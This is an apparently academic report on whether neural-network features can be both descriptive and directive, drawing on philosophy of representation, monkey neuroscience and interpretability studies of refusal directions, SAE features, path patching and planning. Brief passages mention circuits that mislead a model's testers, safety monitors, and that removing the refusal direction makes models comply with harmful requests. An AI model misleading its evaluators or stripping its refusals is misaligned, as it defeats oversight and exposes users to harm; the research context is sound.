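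A history of selection for supporting new uses may solve this problem. Evolution presumably kept eyes partly because animals could learn new uses for what they see, so an animal that learns a new use of vision isn't an eavesdropper on its own eyes. Similarly, if developers keep a model's early layers because they support later fine-tuning well, those layers may also acquire the function of serving future readers. Without such a history, the new use is one-sided. Shea's theory doesn't need this history, because learning from feedback has stabilised the fine-tuned network's behaviour, and the feature's match with the world helps explain that behaviour.

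| Reader | Has the feature adapted to it? | Millikan's theory | Shea's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layer trained with the feature | Yes | Counts | Counts if its use of the feature helps explain the network's success |
| Researcher's probe | No | Eavesdropper | Counts only if network and probe are one system |
| Monitor added after training | No | Eavesdropper | Counts if model and monitor are one system |
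| Layer fine-tuned on a frozen feature | Not for the new task | Eavesdropper, unless the feature is there to serve later training | Counts |

On a rival view, training history is irrelevant. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that an AI system has whatever function its designers, deployers or users give it, and that a component's function is whatever it contributes to the system's function, even if the engineers don't understand the component. Roman builders didn't know about the minerals that make their concrete last in seawater, but on this view the minerals' function was to form plate-like structures that resist fracture, because that is how the concrete did what the Romans wanted. The monitor would therefore count as a reader as soon as somebody deploys it to block dangerous replies.

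The paper argues that interpretability researchers want to explain how a model performs the tasks we use it for now, which may differ from what training stabilised. That is true of much of their work, but they also look for circuits that do things no designer or user wants, such as misleading the people who test the model. Such a circuit contributes nothing to the intended function, so on this proposal it would be hard to say which condition the circuit relies on or which it is supposed to bring about. Training history can explain both if misleading the testers was rewarded during training.

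### Where the chain ends

Even a layer that counts as a reader seems only to turn one hidden state (a set of activations between the input and the output) into another, which the next layer reads. If bringing about the next hidden state were enough to make a feature directive, nearly every feature in a network would be directive. But if it isn't enough, it is unclear how another layer doing the same thing could make the feature directive.

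The regress stops at the effect that the feedback evaluates. Training rewards layer 6 for producing a particular pattern in layer 7 only insofar as that pattern improves the output. So a feature has a directive condition only if the chain of readers leads to an effect that the feedback evaluates. Intermediate conditions, such as muscle contraction in raising an arm, can also count, but only because they lead to that effect. A descriptive reader must also serve some purpose. The robot's scheduler relies on the robot's arrival in order to reserve a dock, and if it had no dock to reserve, the arrival wouldn't matter to its job.

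Unlike the robot's chain, which ends in a warehouse, a language model's chain ends in text. Whether the model brings about that text depends on how it was trained. In pretraining, as Butlin describes it, the model predicts the next word of an existing text, learning adjusts its weights according to the actual word, and the prediction doesn't affect what comes next. If the model gives "Paris" a high probability and the text has "London", the prediction is wrong, not the text. The model's output therefore describes the text. A feature that makes "Paris" more likely directs at most the model's own probabilities.

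When people use such a model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. But Butlin points out that this can't explain why training made the model produce the word, because in pretraining its outputs never affected its inputs. He concludes that a model trained only to predict doesn't choose words for what they make possible later. Many models are trained further by *reinforcement learning*, in which the system learns to produce outputs that lead to more numerical reward. Butlin's example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained this way to give replies that people judged to be good.

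After such training, the chain does end at the text. If a feature's job is to get the reply to recommend a night train, and the reply recommends flying, the reply has gone wrong. A reply on a screen is as much outside the network as a robot in a bay. The chain need not extend to the user buying a ticket unless the reward depended on what users did next.

Hidden states complicate this a little. Attention lets the model read, at a later word, a state it computed at an earlier one, so pretraining can preserve a state because it helps predict a word ten places ahead. During pretraining, the state only anticipates the word, which someone else has already written. Reinforcement learning could then train the model to use the same state to produce the word. This would change the state's direction of fit, though the state itself might hardly change.

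### Triggers and representations

In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) argues that reaching an end isn't enough for directive representation. The challenge in her title comes from the philosopher William Ramsey, who asked what a state has to do in a system to count as a representation. Ramsey discussed mostly descriptive examples, and argued that a state doesn't represent something merely because it reliably responds to it. Ward asks the corresponding question about states that shape behaviour.

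Ward calls a state or structure a *trigger* if it reliably brings about a specific behaviour. The heart's contractions, for example, send nutrients round the body, but they don't command the blood to deliver them. She says that a spinal motor neuron's firing, which makes a muscle contract, is also only a trigger. The heart and the neuron can both fail to do their jobs, so the possibility of failure doesn't by itself show that something is a representation. Premise 1 of the five-step argument can be used to determine a representation's direction of fit, but not whether something is a representation.

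Ward's condition is that a directive state represents an outcome if and only if it makes a *specific causal contribution* to the outcome in a way that is *decouplable* from any particular behaviour. A contribution is specific if fine changes in the state lead to fine changes in the outcome. States of the cerebellum that maintain balance help a person throw a ball, but they don't represent throwing, because they help with all sorts of actions. A state is decouplable if it could bring about the outcome through different behaviours. For example, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex may lead to grasping with different fingers or from different starting positions, depending on the object.

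It doesn't matter whether the state ever uses more than one behaviour. If a state has always led to the same grasp, but would lead to a different one if the animal lost a finger, it still represents grasping. Ward's reason is that mentioning the outcome then explains why the animal manages to grasp things when circumstances change, whereas a trigger's single effect needs only a causal explanation.

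The bee's dance passes her test because bees have to fly differently in different winds to reach the same place. The philosopher Carolyn Price also counts the dance as directive, but on one reading of her view, this is because the same movement can serve different purposes on different flights. Ward objects that a bacterium can use its flagellum to find food on one occasion and to escape on another, however simple its internal mechanism. Price also denies that a navigation system that always guides an animal to its birthplace needs to represent its goal. Ward thinks it could represent that goal, for instance if it made the animal swim in water and fly in air.

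### One word and a whole plan

A feature might do nothing except add 2 to the score that a language model gives the word "Paris". The model converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so adding 2 multiplies the odds of "Paris" by *e*², or about 7.4. A probability of 10% becomes about 45%, and a probability of 0.1% becomes about 0.7%. The contribution is specific, because a slightly stronger feature makes "Paris" slightly more likely. But if the text makes "Paris" very unlikely, the feature has no other way of getting the word written, so it is a trigger on Ward's account.

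By comparison, a feature might make a reply end by recommending the night train. If the user asks about money, the model writes about saving on a hotel, and if the user is in a hurry, it writes about arriving before breakfast. If a researcher inserts a sentence praising the airline halfway through the reply, the model mentions the journey to the airport and returns to the train. The wording differs each time, but the recommendation is the same. If the feature causes this, and changing it from *train* to *coach* makes the model recommend the coach, it meets Ward's condition.

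Affecting many words isn't enough for a feature to count as directing. A feature could produce varied replies full of trains just by raising the scores of two hundred railway words by fixed amounts, but it would then be working like two hundred triggers. To tell this apart from directing, researchers could block the model's usual way of reaching a recommendation and see whether the feature makes it take another. Steering experiments that only count how often a topic comes up would not distinguish the two.

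This test also applies to the robot's feature. If the steering circuit can get the robot to bay 7 from different starting points and around a fallen box, the feature represents arrival there as a goal. If the feature only starts a fixed sequence of wheel movements, it is a trigger for the steering circuit. The scheduler could still use it as a description of where the robot will be, because Ward's condition applies only to directive states. But the feature would then only cause movement through the steering circuit, so it would not have two directions of fit.

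### Objections to Ward

Anything may seem to pass the test if we divide behaviours finely enough. A motor neuron meets its muscle at several junctions, so we could say it has several ways of making the muscle contract. We could also count a heart beating at 80 beats a minute and at 90 as two behaviours. The same difficulty arises for our "Paris" feature if its effect on the word's score passes through dozens of neurons. Ward points out that theories of perception face a similar problem, since they need a rule for when two views of an object count as different stimuli.

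She suggests two replies without fully endorsing either. The purpose of the explanation could determine which behaviours are distinct, but then whether a state represents would depend on what we were trying to explain. Alternatively, two behaviours could count as distinct only if the reader treats them differently. This may be circular, or it may only replace the problem of dividing up behaviours with the problem of dividing up the reader's functions. For a network, the second reply at least suggests measuring whether later circuits respond in the same way whichever neurons carried the effect. If they do, those neurons don't provide different behaviours.

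Another objection is that Ward seems to have things backwards, since philosophers from Lewis to Huttegger hold that a signal is more directive the more tightly it is tied to one response. Ward replies that these philosophers assume the signals are representations and ask only which kind. If tight coupling were enough to make something a representation, the heart's pumping would count as an instruction to the blood. She adds that some of these philosophers may mean that a directive signal is tied to an outcome that different movements can achieve in different circumstances, which is close to her own view.

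A related worry is that varied responses don't make a reader any less passive. Ward notes that Butlin considered and rejected a condition on readers similar to hers, "one-many independence". A tree might close its leaves in response to a chemical but sometimes block the chemical and keep them open. Its response varies, but it seems no better a reader than a tree that always closes its leaves. Ward's condition doesn't count this variation, because keeping the leaves open isn't another way of achieving what closing them achieves.

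Finally, her condition would rule out much of what neuroscientists say about motor commands and goals. Ward accepts this. She cites surveys in which scientists were often unsure when to describe brain activity as representing something, and argues that they need a clear criterion more than a philosopher's approval of their present habits. Researchers who study networks would also have to describe fewer things as representations. A feature that reliably makes a model refuse, by raising the scores of the words that begin refusals, may only trigger the refusal without representing anything.

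## Whether the two circuits read the same feature

This report has assumed so far that the robot's steering circuit and scheduler read the same feature, as premise 4 of the five-step argument requires. Researchers usually find a feature with a probe or an autoencoder, without checking which circuits read it. But each circuit takes its own weighted sum of the activations, so two circuits can use different parts of what a researcher calls one feature. In that case, the network may contain a description and a separate instruction.

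### Two units and a probe

Suppose two units in the robot's network have activations *a* and *b*, which are both 1 when the order is for bay 7 and both 0 otherwise. The steering circuit's weights are (1, 0), so it receives only *a*. The scheduler's weights are (0, 1), so it receives only *b*. A researcher trains a probe along (1, 1), which computes *a* + *b*. The probe gives 2 for every order to bay 7 and 0 for every other order, so it is perfectly accurate.

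Steering and ablation also suggest a single feature. Adding (1, 1) during an order for another bay makes both circuits respond as if the order were for bay 7. Ablating the direction during an order for bay 7 sets both units to 0 and stops both responses. Yet the two circuits have no input in common, as adding (1, −1) during an order for bay 7 shows. This raises *a* to 2 and lowers *b* to 0. The probe still gives 2, but the steering circuit's sum rises by 1 and the scheduler's falls by 1. The robot then drives to bay 7, but the dock has not been reserved.

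Now suppose both circuits have the weights (1, 1). Adding (1, −1) to the state changes neither sum, and any other edit changes both sums by the same amount. A researcher could still give the circuits different values by path patching, which changes the state that only one chosen circuit receives, but the planning circuit could not do this.

Real weights will usually fall in between. If the steering circuit has the weights (1, 0.5) and the scheduler has (0.5, 1), adding (1, 1) raises both sums by 1.5, while adding (1, −1) raises the steering circuit's sum by 0.5 and lowers the scheduler's by 0.5. The two sums always differ by half of *a* − *b*, so if *a* and *b* never differ by more than 0.1 when the robot is working normally, the sums never differ by more than 0.05. For most purposes, the circuits then share their input.

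In a large network, two circuits can both respond to a feature even though their weights have very little in common. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions align, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If two circuits' weights each have a similarity of 0.3 to some feature, and the rest of their weights are at right angles to each other, the similarity between the two sets of weights is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Steering along the feature would affect both circuits, even though each one mostly reads something else.

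### Copies, and why training may separate them

The robot with separate units is not a clear case of separate vehicles, because *a* and *b* are always equal. Suppose a single unit in the planning circuit sets both. On Shea's account of motor commands, a neuron that only passes a command on unchanged adds nothing to the explanation of the system's success, and the same seems true of *a* and *b* if they only copy the planning unit. We could therefore say that the circuits share a vehicle, namely that unit. We can't say this if the planning circuit is able to set *a* and *b* separately.

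Training can produce a planning circuit that reads a different unit from the steering circuit. When a wheel jams, the two circuits need different things from the feature. If both read one shared quantity, gradient descent has to trade off one circuit's needs against the other's. If they read separate units and the planning circuit has some warning of the jam, gradient descent can help both by strengthening *a* and weakening *b*.

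We should therefore expect training to favour separate states when the network has advance information that the two jobs will conflict. This is only an expectation, but several experiments have found separate states in the same group of cells or the same residual stream.

### Evidence and choice in the same neurons

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two monkeys to make judgements about a cloud of red and green dots. In some trials the monkeys had to report which way most of the dots were moving, and in others which colour was more common. The shape and colour of the point they looked at showed which judgement to make, and they answered by moving their eyes to one of two targets. The team analysed 388 recordings from single neurons and 1,014 that combined several neurons, all from in and around a frontal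 area that helps to select eye movements.

Single neurons typically responded to a mixture of motion, colour, the current task and the upcoming choice, but across the whole population these signals formed distinct patterns. While the dots were on the screen, activity moved gradually along one direction towards the choice the monkey was about to make. It also moved out along another direction, and went further when the motion was stronger. The motion signal had faded by the time the dots vanished, but the choice signal remained.

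The motion signal was also present when the monkey was judging colour. Strong motion in a colour trial produced a larger signal than moderate motion in a motion trial, yet it had almost no effect on the monkey's choice. A state can therefore carry much information about the dots without driving the monkey's eye movements.

Shea counts the output of this prefrontal network as purely directive. In his simplified version, one descriptive state varies along two dimensions, motion and colour, and another represents which dimension will earn the reward. The network transforms these states into the output that moves the eyes, so he concludes that even this simple system contains no pushmi-pullyu representations.

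Counting vehicles by cells would give a different answer, because the same neurons contribute to both the evidence and the choice. Shea objects to combining states when this hides how the system works. A single state that combined the dots with the task could predict the same eye movements, but it wouldn't show that the task determines which evidence is used.

Mante and colleagues made their axes for motion, colour, task and choice perpendicular as a step in the calculation, so the right angles are not a finding and could make the separation look cleaner than it is. The better evidence is that motion and choice affected the neurons in different patterns. Colour and choice did so in only one monkey. In the other, monkey F, the colour pattern closely resembled the choice pattern, although there was also a weak separate colour signal. Monkey F may therefore have had a state that both recorded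 the colour and pushed the eyes towards a target, but the team regarded this result as equivocal.

Later analyses make it harder to assign each role to one fixed direction. In *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) found that context, decisions and sensory information are each represented in several dimensions, and that these representations change over time. A direction that carries the decision early in a trial may therefore not carry it later.

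How the task selects the evidence is also uncertain. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models to prefrontal responses and found two mechanisms that fit equally well. In one, the task changes how the prefrontal neurons act on one another, and in the other, it subtly changes the input they receive. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* points out that even a large change in the input affects the decision only to the extent that it lies along a direction that depends on the network's dynamics. If that direction is (0, 1), for example, an input change of (5, 1) contributes only 1.

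### Preparing to move without moving

Neurons in motor cortex become active well before a movement, while the animal is still. *Cortical activity in the null space* (Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues, 2014) proposes that the muscles respond to a weighted combination of many neurons, and that the changes during preparation cancel out in this combination. The usual explanation had been that this early activity is a weaker version of the movement command, too weak to move the muscles.

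The arithmetic is the same as in the robot. Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates. If one neuron speeds up by 10 spikes a second and the other slows down by 10, the sum doesn't change and the muscle stays still. A circuit that gives the first neuron more weight than the second would still register the change. Researchers call activity patterns that don't affect the muscles *output-null* and those that do *output-potent*. Kaufman and colleagues also found evidence that the same mechanism limits what reaches primary motor cortex from the premotor area.

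*Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), a review of this research, describes output-null activity as essential to the overall computation even though it doesn't directly drive the muscles. It must therefore have readers elsewhere. Having other readers doesn't make the activity descriptive, since a plan for a movement is presumably directive before the movement starts. But the example does show how the same neurons can send different signals to different readers at the same moment.

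In *Cortical activity in the null space*, a commentary with the same main title, Lebedev (2017) objects that the explanation appears to contradict some earlier results. In *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, Darlington and Lisberger (2020) studied a frontal area that helps monkeys' eyes follow a moving target. Changes in the area's firing during preparation predicted the later movement, which counts against the idea that preparatory activity is confined to patterns the motor system doesn't read.

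Darlington and Lisberger suggest that the area's output sets a *gain*, which is how strongly visual motion drives the eyes. If the gain rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while nothing is moving, the eyes stay still, because 0.8 times zero is zero. On this account, the downstream circuit can read the activity during both preparation and movement, while its other input, visual motion, changes. But they also found that the population's activity was partly reorganised between the two periods, so even here the brain may not be reusing exactly the same state.

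### Harmfulness and refusal

The best-known candidate for a directive feature in a language model is the *refusal direction*. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. Researchers often assumed that the same direction represented how harmful a request was. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on three open models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

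Chat models like these receive a user's instruction followed by a few fixed markers that show where it ends. When Zhao and colleagues left out the markers, the share of harmful instructions that the models refused fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2. This suggested that the models form much of their refusal after processing the instruction, so the team compared the activations at the instruction's last token with those at the last marker.

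Models mostly refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones, so comparing ordinary requests would have done little to separate harmfulness from refusal. The team therefore looked at the models' mistakes. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that a model wrongly accepted mostly resembled other harmful requests, and harmless ones that it wrongly refused mostly resembled other harmless ones. At the last marker, these requests instead resembled others that had received the same response.

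The team then calculated two directions. The harmfulness direction was the average difference between harmful and harmless instructions, measured at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction was the average difference between refused and accepted instructions, measured at the last marker. When added to harmless instructions at the best layer for each, the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

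Since both directions can cause refusals, counting refusals can't show that they do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights, the correct answer is "No", which is also the kind of word that begins a refusal. A direction that makes the model treat the request as harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", while one that only promotes refusal should leave it as "No".

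The harmfulness direction changed the answers to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The results held for the other models and other versions of the question.

The harmfulness direction seems descriptive and seems to have at least two uses, since it affects both whether the model refuses and how it answers a question about harm. Both uses work properly only if the request is harmful, so they have the same direction of fit. The refusal direction looks more like a directive state or, by Ward's standard, a trigger for certain words.

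This separation is good evidence against treating a single "danger" feature as both a record of harm and an instruction to refuse. But it doesn't rule out the two-reader case, because that case concerns a single condition, and a harmful request and a refusal in reply are two different conditions. For the refusal direction, the second reader would have to be a circuit that relies on the reply going on to be a refusal, perhaps to set a suitable tone or suggest an alternative. Zhao and colleagues did not look for such a circuit.

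The monkey results also leave open whether another part of the brain reads the choice signal to predict where the eyes will go, because the separate states are for different conditions, the colour of the dots and the movement of the eyes. Corollary discharge would involve this kind of reading.

### Input features and output features

Zhao and colleagues studied two features, but autoencoders produce thousands. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish *input features*, which mainly capture patterns in the model's input text, from *output features*, which mainly influence the words it produces. They sampled 100 autoencoder latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, 2,600 from the smaller model and 4,200 from the larger.

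They began by estimating which tokens each latent promotes. They applied the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores, directly to the latent's direction and kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens. A latent's *input score* is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. Its *output score* measures how much more likely the listed tokens become when the researchers strongly amplify the latent after a neutral opening, "In my experience,".

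Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. One at layer 8, which responded to the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model only repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another at layer 22, which promoted the word "hair", had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Latents in the first half of the network generally had high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third had the reverse.

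The input and output scores don't measure direction of fit, so they don't show that networks keep descriptive and directive features apart, with descriptions in the early layers and instructions in the late ones. Suppose a late latent becomes active after "she brushed her" and promotes "hair". Its input score would be zero because "hair" isn't the word that activates it, but its activity would still depend on the text as much as the "primary" latent's does. Even a high output score wouldn't make the latent an instruction in a model trained only to predict text.

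The output score also relies on strong amplification, which can exaggerate what a latent does at its ordinary values, as Che and Li found with the latent for unfamiliar names. Both scores depend on matching a latent to particular words. Latents in the middle layers scored low on both, and Arad and colleagues suggest that they have intermediate roles. If one circuit used a feature to plan a reply and another used it to anticipate that reply, the feature would probably be in these layers, where neither score would detect it.

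*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) gives a reason to expect some overlap between a feature's input and output roles. It adds descriptions of a feature's effect on output to the usual descriptions based on input. The output-based descriptions were often more abstract versions of the input-based ones. Combining the two worked best, both on tests of what activates a feature and on tests of what the feature does.

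Many features therefore have typical causes and typical effects that are worth describing separately. This is some evidence that one feature can have both an input role and an output role but, like evidence from probes and steering, it doesn't establish the feature's direction of fit.

### How many features are there?

The researcher chooses how many latents an autoencoder has, and that choice can affect the list of features. A larger autoencoder may have several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent, which researchers call *feature splitting*. For example, a small autoencoder trained on the robot might have one latent for "bound for bay 7", while a larger one might have separate latents for going there loaded and going there empty.

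This kind of split only slightly weakens premise 4, because on any one run the robot is either loaded or empty, and both circuits can read whichever latent is active. The circuits would then share two features instead of one. Similarly, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that in language models, latents whose directions are very similar to a probe's tend to steer the model about equally well, so it may not matter much which of them a researcher calls "the" feature.

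The more serious problem is that an autoencoder's latents don't depend on which circuits read the activations. In the robot example, the circuits read separate units that are always equal. An autoencoder can reconstruct these activations with one latent along (1, 1), or with two latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Training favours using few latents at a time, so it would normally produce one. That latent reflects the units rising together, and it would be the same if both circuits had the weights (1, 1). So finding a single latent is no evidence that two circuits share an input.

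Whether the circuits read one feature or two also depends on the layer and token. If a researcher finds a latent for danger at layer 8 and another at layer 22, the shared label may hide a transformation between them, such as from a record of harm to a refusal. The five-step argument concerns a single occurrence of a state, at one layer and one token in one run of the network, so two occurrences of the same direction with different roles would support it no more than the rat's place cell does.

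Some facts about the vehicle still don't change with the dictionary. The circuits' weights stay the same whichever autoencoder we train, and so do the activations the network produces on ordinary inputs. These determine how far the quantities that reach the two circuits vary together. In the robot with separate units, adding (1, −1) changes the two sums in opposite directions, whether we list one feature or two. So we can say how much of their input two circuits share, even if we can't say exactly how many features the network has.

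### Could each reader have its own vehicle?

If readers matter this much, perhaps they should also determine what counts as one vehicle. Neuroscientists already identify directions in neural activity partly by their readers. For example, *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* defines each brain region's "movement" directions as those in which its activity best matches that of the motor areas that drive licking. The "movement-null" directions are at right angles to these.

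Someone could go further and hold that each vehicle belongs to a single reader. The steering circuit and the scheduler would then have different vehicles even if they had identical weights. This would make Premise 4 false by definition and the two-reader case impossible.

A circuit can determine which property of a state matters even if other circuits read the same property. People who read a printed notice respond to the shapes of the letters and not to the weight of the paper, and any number of them can respond to the same shapes. Similarly, if both circuits have the weights (1, 1), they both respond to *a* + *b*, and the activations aren't divided into one vehicle for steering and another for scheduling.

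The proposal also makes some explanations worse. Suppose the planning circuit marks bay 5 by mistake when the order is for bay 7. The robot drives to bay 5, and the scheduler reserves the dock there. One wrong state explains why both circuits picked the same wrong bay. If each circuit had its own state, we would need to explain why two wrong states agree, and the natural explanation is that they are the same state.

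Shea makes a similar argument about how the brain estimates numbers. Activity in part of the parietal cortex correlates with the number of items, whether the animal sees objects or hears sounds, and the brain uses this activity for several tasks. He argues that treating it as one common register explains those tasks better than assuming a separate representation for each. He also discusses an area of visual cortex that processes colour and affects a motion area both directly and through a third area. He treats this as one representation that works by two routes.

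In both examples, all the readers rely on the state to match the world, so neither involves two directions of fit. But both suggest that readers can, in principle, share a vehicle. An opponent could reply that Shea counts vehicles by what makes a good explanation, and that people may disagree about which explanation is best. That leaves some room for choice in borderline cases, such as the weights (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). It leaves much less when the planning circuit regularly sets *a* and *b* to different values, because an explanation that mentions only their sum will then give the wrong predictions.

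Premise 4 can be restated without the word "vehicle" for anyone who still prefers to give each circuit its own vehicle. The restated premise is that both circuits respond to the same quantity in the same run, and that the network cannot change this quantity for one circuit alone. This is true of the robot whose circuits both have the weights (1, 1), but false of a robot whose planning circuit sets *a* and *b* separately.

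## What experiments on trained networks show

Although a network can't change a shared quantity for one circuit alone, researchers can. Four findings together would establish a two-reader case in a trained network:

1. Both circuits respond to the same direction, at the same layer and token in the same run.
2. If researchers change the feature only as the acting circuit receives it, the network's behaviour shifts towards the outcome that the new value marks.
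3. If they change it only as the other circuit receives it, the network's forecasts or inferences about that outcome shift instead.
4. Training kept the link to the acting circuit because the feature brought the outcome about, and the link to the other circuit because the feature matched the outcome.

The edits show what each circuit does with the feature, but determining which side is at fault in a mismatch also requires evidence about training. One way to get that evidence is to make the feature less reliable and resume training. Suppose somebody waxes the warehouse floor, and the robot now reaches the marked bay in only 40 of 100 runs. Reserving the dock there now loses an average of 0.2 points (2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2), so further training should weaken the scheduler's response to the feature. The steering circuit should keep responding to it unless something else would get more than 40 of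 100 orders to the right bay.

### Patching one path at a time

Steering experiments usually change a feature for every circuit that reads it. Suppose a researcher overwrites the mark for bay 7 with the mark for bay 5, and the robot drives to bay 5 while the scheduler reserves the dock there. We would expect this if both circuits read the feature, but also if only the steering circuit read it and the scheduler computed the destination from the wheel commands. Even if both circuits do read the feature, the action and the forecast change together, so the experiment can't show which circuit is responsible for which.

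Path patching avoids this problem by changing a state for one chosen reader. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to trace a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Applied to the robot, it would work as follows:

1. Run the network on an order for bay 7 and save all the activations.
2. Run it on an order for bay 5 and save the feature's value.
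3. Go back to the order for bay 7 and give the feature its bay 5 value. Hold the components on every other route at their saved values, and record what the steering circuit now receives.
4. Run the order for bay 7 once more, changing only the steering circuit's input to the recorded one. Let everything after the steering circuit run normally.

If both circuits read the feature, patching it into the steering circuit should send the robot to bay 5 while the scheduler reserves the dock at bay 7. Patching it into the scheduler instead should send the robot to bay 7 and reserve the dock at bay 5. If the scheduler relies on the wheel commands, patching the steering circuit will move both the robot and the reservation to bay 5, and patching the scheduler will change nothing.

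Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths through a network. Whenever a component has several consumers, they make a copy of it for each one. Their example is a network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each of which adds its result to a running total:

*G*(*x*) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*.

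The output of *f*₀ has two readers here, since it goes both to *f*₁ and straight to the final total. Numbering each occurrence of the input gives

*G*(*x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀.

If all four inputs are the same, the network behaves as it did before. If we change only *x*₃, *f*₁ receives a changed result from *f*₀, while the final total still receives *f*₀'s original result.

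The researchers used this method to test a standard explanation of how a small two-layer transformer repeats earlier text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a language model can continue with "athan" because one attention head records which token came before each token, and a later head uses that record to find what followed "N" last time. The later head has separate inputs that determine what it searches for, where it searches and what it copies. Simple explanations of these three inputs accounted for 49%, 53% and 64% of the heads' effect when tested separately, but only 28% when tested together. Adding a few more paths raised the combined figure to 49%. A researcher who finds that two circuits both respond to a feature may also have found only part of the information each circuit uses.

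A large network has too many possible readers to patch one by one. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, describes a way to use gradients to estimate the effect of every substitution with only two forward passes and one backward pass. Researchers could use these estimates to choose likely readers and then patch only those.

Path patching takes its new value from a real run, which partly meets Che and Li's demand for natural values. But the combination is unnatural, because in an unedited robot the steering circuit never receives bay 5 while the scheduler receives bay 7. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that an explanation can have a small average error and still fail badly on some inputs, so researchers should look separately at the few runs in which the robot misses the marked bay.

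### Planned rhyme words

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic linked features into circuits to explain ten kinds of behaviour in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one experiment, the model had to follow a line ending in "grab it" with a line that rhymed. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, and the second line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". The researchers add that these are ordinary word features, which are also active when the model reads the words.

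One feature therefore seems to serve for both reading a word and planning it. But like the rat's place cell, it has its two roles at different times. When the model reads "rabbit", the feature should match a word that is already there. At the line break, it concerns a word that will come at the end of the next line. A two-reader case would need both roles at the line break, with one circuit making the next line end in "rabbit" and another relying on that ending.

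The circuit that chooses the words leading up to a rhyme could be relying on the planned rhyme. In a 2026 experiment, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave a Claude model the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, they found "fight" represented as the planned rhyme, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they swapped the direction for "fight" with the direction for "light", the line ended in "morning light". So the plan affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

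Choosing "morning" makes sense only if "light" is about to follow, just as bracing the legs makes sense only if the arm is about to go up. The circuit that chose "morning" may therefore be relying on the planned ending, or it may be helping to carry out the plan, since "morning" also makes "light" a more natural next word. The same doubt arose about whether the leg muscles prepare for the arm movement or help to produce it.

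Gurnee and colleagues swapped the plan at every token, so the change reached both whatever chose the earlier word and whatever chose the rhyme. Path patching could at least show whether separate circuits choose the two words. If researchers gave the new plan only to the circuit that chooses the earlier word, the model might write "morning fight".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, describe the Claude 3.5 Haiku study as qualitative and propose much simpler tests, which they ran on many models. *What's the plan?* reports that steering could change the rhyme a model generated, for example to one in "-ight", and its answer to a question. These results make it less likely that the Claude findings are peculiar to one model or method, but they don't distinguish between the circuits that use the plan.

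It is also unclear why training kept these plans. A model trained only to predict text could use "fight" to predict both how somebody else's line will end and the words leading up to it, and both uses would be descriptive. Both Claude models had further training after learning to predict text, but the rhyme experiments don't show whether that training rewarded them for reaching the rhymes they had planned.

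### Plans in games

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a board and onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network learned through *model-free* reinforcement learning, meaning that its designers gave it no explicit model for predicting the results of its moves. The board had 64 squares and four boxes, and each of the network's three layers kept 32 numbers for every square.

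They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. "Never" was a possible answer to both. A probe for a single square had only 160 weights, one for each pairing of the 32 numbers with the five possible answers, so it had little capacity to work out a route. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board alone. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the probes became more accurate during the wait, which suggests that the network was improving its plan.

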